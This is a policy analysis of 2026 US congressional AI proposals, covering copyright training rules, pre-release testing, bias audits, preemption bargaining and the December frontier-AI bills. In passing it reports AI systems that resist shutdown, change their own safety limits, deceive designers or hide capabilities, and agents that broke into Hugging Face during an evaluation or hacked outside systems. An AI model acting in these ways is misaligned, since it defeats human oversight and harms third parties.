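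Companies train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it under copyright, and often without asking the owners. To decide whether such copying is fair use, judges weigh its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much of the work the company copied, and the effect on the work's market. Copying is more likely to qualify if it is "transformative", meaning that it gives the material a new purpose.

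Title XV would replace the case-by-case weighing of fair use with a fixed rule for AI. Under the bill text from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, copying or "computational processing" of copyrighted works without authorisation to train or develop AI "shall not constitute fair use". Buying a book would not authorise a developer to train on it, because the buyer does not get the right to copy it. The rule is not limited to commercial use, although its heading mentions "commercial use". It would apply to OpenAI and to a university that trained a small model on old newspapers to study how language changes.

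Title XV does not specify whether the rule applies to models already trained. Courts would normally presume that it does not, but Blackburn calls the rule a "clarification", so copyright owners could argue that it describes what the law has always been.

The draft would also have courts presume that a model incorporates copyrighted material if it was built by distillation, which means training a new model on the output of an existing one. The developer could rebut this by showing either that it had used only authorised material or that the new model neither contains nor can reproduce copyrighted expression from the older model's training data. It would need "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases.

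Without a rule like this, a company could avoid the ban by distilling a model that someone else had trained on pirated books. But a start-up that distils a free model usually cannot find out what the model's maker trained it on, so the start-up could lose in court even if nobody had done anything wrong.

Title XV would also treat AI output that "reproduces or derives from" copyrighted works as infringement, with no exception for parody or short quotations. The White House, too, wants to protect creators from AI output that infringes their rights, so the main conflict is over training.

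Title XIII would help copyright owners find out whether a company had trained on their work. An owner would swear to a good-faith belief that a developer had used the work to train a generative model. A court clerk, not a judge, would then issue a subpoena for copies or records. Owners could ask only about their own works and would have to keep what they received confidential.

If the developer ignored the subpoena, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. MeriTalk calls this a presumption of infringement, which is inaccurate under current law because the copying might be fair use. If Congress also passed Title XV, the developer would lose that defence and MeriTalk's description would be nearly right.

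### Where the courts stood in late 2026

The White House believes that unlicensed training is legal, but it asks Congress not to do anything that would affect how the courts decide the matter. That would rule out both Title XV and a law declaring all training fair use.

The courts still have much to decide on AI and copyright. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, counted 139 US copyright suits against AI companies by the end of August.

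| Case | Ruling on fair use | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (California, June 2025) | Training was fair use; keeping a library of pirated books was not | Training was highly transformative |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* (California, June 2025) | Fair use | The authors had not shown harm to their market |
| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (appeals court, September 2026) | Not fair use | ROSS built a competing product |

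The reasoning in the two California rulings differs more than their outcomes suggest. According to Contreras (2026), the judge in the Meta case thought that training a language model would usually not be fair use, but Meta won because the authors' lawyers had argued the case poorly. Anthropic settled the *Bartz* case, so no appeals court will review that ruling.

ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, used summaries of court decisions from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the Third Circuit's decision as the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. The judges stressed that it was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expected other courts to test its reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond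 Westlaw Content Fight*.

Both sides of the wider dispute reacted strongly. Madigan (2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court did "a disservice to fair use" and misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways.

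The rulings so far give some support to the White House's belief. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) describes growing agreement among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but sharp disagreement on other issues. Title XV would prospectively reverse the *Bartz* ruling on training, so it would be more than a "clarification".

### Should Congress wait?

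Creators have good reason not to want to wait for the courts, because companies can keep training while the lawsuits continue, and some models already compete with the people whose work they were trained on. The White House suggests letting copyright owners negotiate payment as a group without breaking antitrust law, but it does not want that legislation to address when a company needs a licence. A company that believes it can train for free has little reason to offer much. Title XV would give creators far more bargaining power.

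The ban would also be expensive. Latham & Watkins warns that developers would need to show that they were authorised to use all their training material. A large training set includes millions of web pages whose owners are hard to identify, let alone pay. Google could afford more licences than a start-up could, and foreign developers might train elsewhere under looser rules. The Foundation for American Innovation lists the ban among provisions that it thinks would irreparably damage American technological leadership.

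"Irreparable" is speculative, but the ban is broader than it needs to be. Congress could instead target pirated copies and models whose output replaces the original works. That would address many of the creators' complaints and stay closer to court rulings, but it would still go against the White House's request to leave the matter alone.

### Testing advanced models before release

Title VI would apply to AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This threshold is easy to apply, but it is a rough guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less computing. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

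The Energy Department's testing programme would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". These incidents include:

- loss of control, for example if a system pursues goals its designers did not intend, changes its own safety limits or resists being shut down
- use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, a terrorist group or another enemy of the United States
- threats to critical infrastructure
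- "scheming", in which a system deceives its designers or operators, perhaps by hiding what it can do
- significant damage to civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets

Some of these definitions would be hard to use. Loss of control includes any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which could cover a chatbot that writes 600 words despite its operator's limit of 500. The effect on labour markets depends mostly on what employers do with a model, and a laboratory test can't measure that.

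Government specialists would attack each system to find its weaknesses, using methods at least as good as those real attackers are likely to use. Independent assessors would take part where feasible. The developer would then receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures.

If asked, developers would have to give the department whatever it needed for the programme. That could include a system's code, training data and weights (the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves). A developer that refused, or released a system without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The duty to take part could begin as soon as a company took steps to start training.

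The testing programme would give the government information about AI systems, but no power to block a release because of the results. Title VI bans a release only if the developer has not taken part in the programme or has withheld material. A company that cooperated could release its model after an alarming report, and the text does not clearly require it to wait for the report.

Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress, including licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options, "including potential nationalization", for preventing or managing superintelligence if that seemed likely to arise. Title VI defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks, work independently for long periods and potentially modify itself to escape human control. The Foundation for American Innovation attacks the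 draft for having the department study nationalisation. The department could only propose nationalisation, but the idea is far from Trump's "minimally burdensome" policy. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The White House wants no "new federal rulemaking body" for AI. Title VI of the draft arguably complies, because its programme would belong to an existing department and mainly run tests and give advice. The two conflict over what developers should be compelled to do. The White House would have national security agencies consult developers about the most advanced models, but it does not recommend that developers submit anything before a release.

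### The case for testing and Leong's objection

Testing before release matters most when a company cannot undo the release, as when it publishes a model's weights and anyone can keep a copy. Companies also want to release quickly, which gives them a reason to interpret their own tests generously. The government has classified knowledge about weapons, so its testers may recognise dangerous capabilities that a company's staff would miss.

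These reasons support government testing more than the design of Title VI. If the purpose is to stop dangerous releases, it is odd to let a company release a system that tested badly. Evaluations can be dangerous too, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one. Later proposals in Congress take other approaches. For example, the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office describes independent verification organisations.

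Brenda Leong of ZwillGen objects to what developers would have to hand over. She told Duball that no US regulator has ever made "surrendering your entire intellectual property to a government agency on demand" a condition of operating. She sees constitutional problems involving due process and "regulatory takings", in which a regulation deprives an owner of property without compensation. She also asks what would stop the government from using or profiting from the material.

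The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). It held that trade secrets can be property, but that the government could require a pesticide maker to submit secret data in order to sell its product, if the company knew in advance how officials might use the data. That ruling helps Blackburn, but the Court was less willing in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) to treat permission to sell an ordinary product as a special benefit that the government can exchange for property, so the outcome of a challenge to Title VI is uncertain.

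Leong's practical concern is easier to assess. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the product, so a collection of several companies' weights would be very attractive to foreign spies. Title VI has no rules on where the department must store them, who may see them or when it must delete them. But the department has long experience guarding nuclear secrets, and federal law already punishes officials who disclose trade secrets. Blackburn could answer much of the objection by having the department test models on the developers' own computers and limiting how it may use the results.

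### Audits for political bias

According to a summary by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, Title VIII would combat a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures" in AI systems. Every provider of a "high-risk" system would have to hire an independent auditor each year to look for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation. The auditor would get access to all relevant systems and information, and the provider would send the results to the FTC within 180 days. Larger AI companies would also have to give all their staff yearly ethics training from a curriculum set by the FTC.

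The audits might not cover the systems Blackburn complains about. They apply to high-risk systems, meaning those whose use poses a significant risk to health, safety, rights or economic security, for example in hiring, education or policing. A general chatbot that insults a senator might not qualify, though the FTC could decide that it does.

Auditors could test decision-making systems fairly well. For example, they could give hiring software pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant volunteered for Republicans or Democrats, then compare the scores. Auditing a chatbot's answers about abortion or immigration is much harder, because the auditor first has to decide what a neutral answer would be, and Title VIII doesn't define viewpoint discrimination.

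The White House wants Congress to stop federal officials from coercing AI companies over content for partisan or ideological reasons, and to give Americans a way to seek redress when agencies try to do so.

Mandatory audits do not directly violate that principle. Title VIII requires providers to look for bias but not to remove it, so a company could report a biased result and leave its model unchanged. Blackburn could also argue that she is asking for neutrality, the opposite of a partisan agenda.

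In practice, few companies would ignore a bad audit after sending it to their regulator. Officials chosen by the president would decide which systems need audits and see the results, so they could press a company to change its system's answers without issuing an order. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use their regulatory power to coerce companies into suppressing speech, but informal pressure is hard to prove. Conservatives might also be less supportive of the audits if a Democratic president's appointees were reading them. Title VIII therefore fits the White House's principle poorly, especially for chatbots. Audits of hiring software are easier to defend because they examine how a system treats people rather than what it tells them.

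### Political neutrality in federal purchases

Title XVI covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. These would have to follow "unbiased artificial intelligence principles", including truthfulness, nonpartisanship and "ideological neutrality". The definition of neutrality is somewhat one-sided, because its only example of an "ideological dogma" is diversity, equity and inclusion.

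Vendors could meet several of the principles by disclosing the instructions and evaluations behind a model. If an agency cancelled a contract because the vendor had broken the rules and failed to fix the problem, the vendor would pay for removing the model. The White House budget office could make exceptions for national security systems.

Title XVI codifies the president's policy more clearly than any other part of the draft. MeriTalk reports that the White House budget office had already given agencies until early March 2026 to comply with Trump's order on neutral models. The title would therefore change little at first, but a later president could not simply revoke it.

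It is also easier to reconcile with the White House's position on coercion, because a government can choose what it buys and a company can decline to sell. But if a vendor sold everyone the same model, the government's preferences could affect the answers private customers get.

### Digital replicas and electricity bills

The draft and the White House are much closer on digital replicas. Title XII would let people control realistic AI copies of their voice and appearance, and their heirs could keep that right for up to 70 years after their death. Both Title XII and the White House's proposal would make exceptions for news, satire and parody. The draft would also preserve rights to sue under state law that existed the day before enactment, a later cut-off than the one in the 2025 bill it copies.

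The draft and the White House also agree that households should not pay for the electricity that data centres need. Title XI would have the Energy Secretary sign agreements in which companies with data centres of 20 megawatts or more promise to pay for new power supplies and grid upgrades. A company that refused would lose only the federal incentives that the secretary chose to withhold, although Barnes & Thornburg describes the agreements as a requirement. The White House would also speed up federal permits for data centres and their power plants, which Title XI would not do.

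## The attempt in Congress to trade federal protections for preemption

Both March documents imply a bargain in which states give up some power over AI and the public gets federal protections in return. Blackburn's draft offers strict protections and takes little power from the states, while the White House asked for far more preemption and offered lighter rules. Members of Congress and the White House tried several other versions during the rest of 2026, but none had become law by December.

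| Date | Proposal | State laws it would override | For how long | Offered in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Blackburn's draft | Mainly new laws on digital replicas | No end date | Rules on children, liability, copyright and testing |
| 20 March | White House framework | "Unduly" burdensome AI laws, with exceptions | No end date | Lighter rules, mostly on children |
| 4 June | Great American AI Act | Laws on AI development | Three years | Safety plans and audits for large developers |
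| 10 June (reported) | White House offer | State AI laws | Three years | KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification |
| September | Senate negotiators' text | Laws on certain risks from advanced models | Not reported | A duty of care and a power to block models |
| December | Three bills on advanced AI | None that are stronger than the federal rules | Not applicable | A federal regulator that could block models |

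### Why a deal needs both parties

Most Senate bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate and reach a final vote, and Republicans held 53 seats in 2026. A preemption bill therefore needed at least seven votes from outside the party, and more if Republicans such as Josh Hawley refused to support it. The sponsors of the 2025 moratorium avoided this by putting it in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. But provisions in such a bill have to affect federal spending or revenue, which helps explain why senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on funding.

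Most Republican leaders wanted a single national standard that industry had helped to write. Thom Tillis, who cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, thought companies should first work out how to regulate themselves and Congress could then "codify some of" their rules. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). She could therefore still accept preemption in exchange for a strong standard.

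Opponents of preemption can wait, because if Congress does nothing, state AI laws stay in force and states can pass more of them. Trump's order might have put pressure on Democrats if federal lawyers had started getting state laws struck down, since Democrats would then have had less to lose by agreeing to preemption. But the Justice Department had won no such ruling, so supporters of preemption had to offer something Democrats wanted more than the state laws they already had.

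### Who endorsed Blackburn's draft

On 22 April, Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office named 22 organisations and a former FBI agent as supporters of her draft. Ten of the organisations represent songwriters, authors, film studios, news publishers or other copyright owners. The list also includes conservative groups, parents' and child-safety groups, and four organisations concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It doesn't include an AI developer or another member of Congress.

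Most supporters praised the part of the draft that concerned them. The Copyright Alliance liked the provisions on AI training. ParentsSOS, a group of parents whose children died after online harms, called KOSA "the gold standard". The AI Policy Network welcomed the Energy Department's tests. Some avoided endorsing the whole text. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, for example, called several provisions "a strong starting point for bipartisan negotiation".

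Few of the draft's endorsers mentioned preemption. Mike Davis and the Alliance for a Better Future did, and the Alliance said the draft handled the issue "with care and thoughtfulness". The endorsements are therefore good evidence of support for the protections, but only weak evidence that the endorsers wanted to trade them for preemption. AI companies had the most to gain from preemption, but they had little reason to endorse the draft because it would have exposed them to new lawsuits, imposed age checks and licence fees, and left most state laws in place.

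Blackburn said it was now Congress's turn to write something "that can pass both the House and Senate".

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft with two more members of each party. Their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would, for three years, preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would not preempt laws on the use or deployment of AI, so Colorado could still require landlords to tell tenants about automated decisions.

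Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a document from Trahan's office that names some of the state laws the bill would preempt, including California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data and part of its law on watermarking AI content. The document says that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call notes that the bill does not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it.

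In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plans would have to explain how the developer protects its model weights, responds to safety incidents and manages risks from models it uses only internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Breaking the safety rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal standards.

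This is close to an even exchange, because companies would still have to do much of what California's SB 53 requires. States would mainly lose the power to demand more. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), complained that the bill would turn today's floor for state AI laws "into a federal ceiling". Steinhauser thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

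Both men's organisations had endorsed Blackburn's draft six weeks earlier. Their positions are consistent, because her draft has no general clause overriding state AI laws. Carson's "ceiling" would apply only to AI development and last three years, but he has a point about timing. Three years is a long time in AI, and during that period states could not respond to a new danger in how companies build models. Congress would have to act instead, which it has rarely managed to do on technology.

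Obernolte introduced a more focused bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. Its requirements would depend on the developer's size, and it would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Roll Call reported that Obernolte and Trahan's measure would still preempt state laws on AI development for three years. The House had not voted on it. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

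### The White House's offer on children and digital replicas

*White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) summarises an Axios report that the White House was also negotiating with senators. Under the proposed deal, Congress would block state AI regulation for three years and pass KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and federal age verification. Blackburn was leading the work on the text.

This differed greatly from her March draft, which would preempt much less. It was closer to the five-year pause she had negotiated with Ted Cruz in 2025, which would have spared state laws on children's online safety and people's likenesses. In June 2026, the White House was offering federal laws on the same two subjects and a shorter pause.

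The June offer was a less even exchange than Obernolte and Trahan's. States also regulate hiring software, loan decisions and catastrophic risk, which the offered bills do not address. If the three-year block covered those laws too, a job applicant rejected by an algorithm could lose a right to an explanation and gain nothing comparable. Even the protection for children would have been uncertain. KOSA lets states go further than federal law, but the block could still have overridden a state rule on AI companions unless the senators exempted it.

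The offer included bills that many senators already supported. This made it attractive, but it also made preemption look like a large concession, because senators could try to pass the bills without accepting it. Stan also reports that free-speech groups objected to the package, so adding age verification brought in opponents who might not have fought over preemption.

The package does not seem to have reached the Senate as a bill.

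### The Senate talks in September

The most serious Senate negotiations concerned the risks of advanced AI. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Cruz were working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Pressure on them grew after AI agents hacked outside systems and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that many people building AI thought it could kill everyone within the decade.

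The senators published no text. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported the terms from aides and others involved in the talks. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

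Rozen (2026) later reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were still debating all of this.

Under these terms, states would have lost less than under the other offers made since June. The preemption would probably have affected parts of SB 53, but not state laws on chatbots for children, automated decisions or voice cloning. The federal government would have gained more power over developers than either March document proposed, since even Blackburn's testing programme would not let officials block a model that did badly in tests.

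Even so, the talks failed. Senators disagreed about how far to go. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a dispute over who should run the safety tests. Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. Time was also short. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on children's safety, and by September the House was due to meet for only one more week before the November elections, and the Senate for three.

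Trump was the bigger obstacle. He had asked Congress for a national framework in December and again in March, but in September he called the danger from AI a "hoax" and said the government already had enough power over the companies. Rozen took this to mean that Trump would not sign a bill with new rules. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Democrats would not give up state laws without new federal rules, so Trump's rejection of new rules left Thune and Cruz with little to offer in exchange.

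Safety advocates were also demanding more. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), a coalition called for binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits, with states free to add stricter rules. It wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The signatories included four organisations that had endorsed Blackburn's draft in April: ARI, the Alliance for Secure AI, Encode AI and the Institute for Family Studies.

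On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress, and that he was "frustrated by that".

Later that day, Trump announced that he and the leaders of several AI companies had signed an accord to "self-police", with internal and external reviews of their technology, as Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported. The accord let the White House respond to public concern without a statute, but it did not help companies that wanted relief from state laws, because a voluntary agreement cannot preempt them.

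Companies were also lobbying for their own versions. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could forestall stronger regulation later. The same worry applies to any bargain over preemption, because Congress may feel little pressure to return to the subject once it has passed a weak law.

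### The elections and Blackburn's departure

Democrats won control of the Senate in November with a net gain of four seats, giving them at least 51 from January, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). They will decide which bills come up for a vote, and Cantwell is in line to take over the Commerce Committee from Cruz. A bill would still need 60 votes, so Democrats would need about nine Republicans. It would also need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

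The Senate is losing both Blackburn, who wrote the March draft, and Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the September talks. Blackburn won the Tennessee governorship and has to resign from the Senate to take office. Motycka, in *The Quiet Race to Be Blackburn's Senate Replacement*, expects her to resign moments before her inauguration on 16 January. If she stays in the Senate until then, she will be able to appoint her own successor, according to WIVK's *Marsha Blackburn Wins Tennessee Governor's Race, Senate Vacancy Now in Focus* (2026). Klobuchar won the governorship of Minnesota, according to Skinner (2026) in *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*.

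Blackburn does not appear to have formally introduced her draft by early December. If she did so now, it would lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January. She could introduce it again in her last two weeks as a senator, but someone else would then have to take it over. As governor, she will sign or veto the kind of state AI laws that the White House wants Congress to override.

### The bills of December 2026

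In early December, Congress had three major proposals on advanced AI. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations for testing.

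The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before the companies used them internally. Regulators could also limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities and require a minimum level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

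It is too early to rule out preemption. Maloy is the only Republican among the sponsors. Obernolte, who sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, is not formally a sponsor of Trahan's new version, though she has said they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues do not give his reason, but an obvious possibility is that he still wants preemption. The proposals are also opening positions, written mostly by members of the party that had just won the election. If Democrats need nine Republican senators and Trump's signature, the most likely Republican demand is some limit on state laws.

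### What survives from the March documents

The child-safety and digital-replica titles are the parts of Blackburn's draft most likely to become law. KOSA, the GUARD Act and the NO FAKES Act all have bipartisan support and Senate committee approval, and each could pass without her draft.

Compulsory testing of advanced models has also survived in a different form. In September, Hawley was still promoting the Energy Department programme behind Title VI as a way to "put a little more process around" tests he believed the administration was already doing informally. The December bills would use the Commerce Department instead and add the power to block a release. The SAFE AI Act would give new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the office that Title IX would write into law. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.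 This liability is narrower than the product liability in Title VII, but it fits poorly with the White House's warning against open-ended liability.

Obernolte and Trahan adopted the White House framework's idea that states should not regulate AI development, but made the restriction temporary. The December proposals drop it, and they also fit poorly with the White House's request that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body. The recommendation to protect households from data centres' electricity costs did better for a while. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on the subject as the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the elections.

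None of the later offers seems to include the repeal of Section 230, the audits for political bias or the ban on unlicensed training. The ban would be the greatest loss for Blackburn's coalition. Several of the copyright groups that endorsed her draft in April specifically praised the ban, and the NO FAKES Act would give them control over digital replicas but no payment for training.
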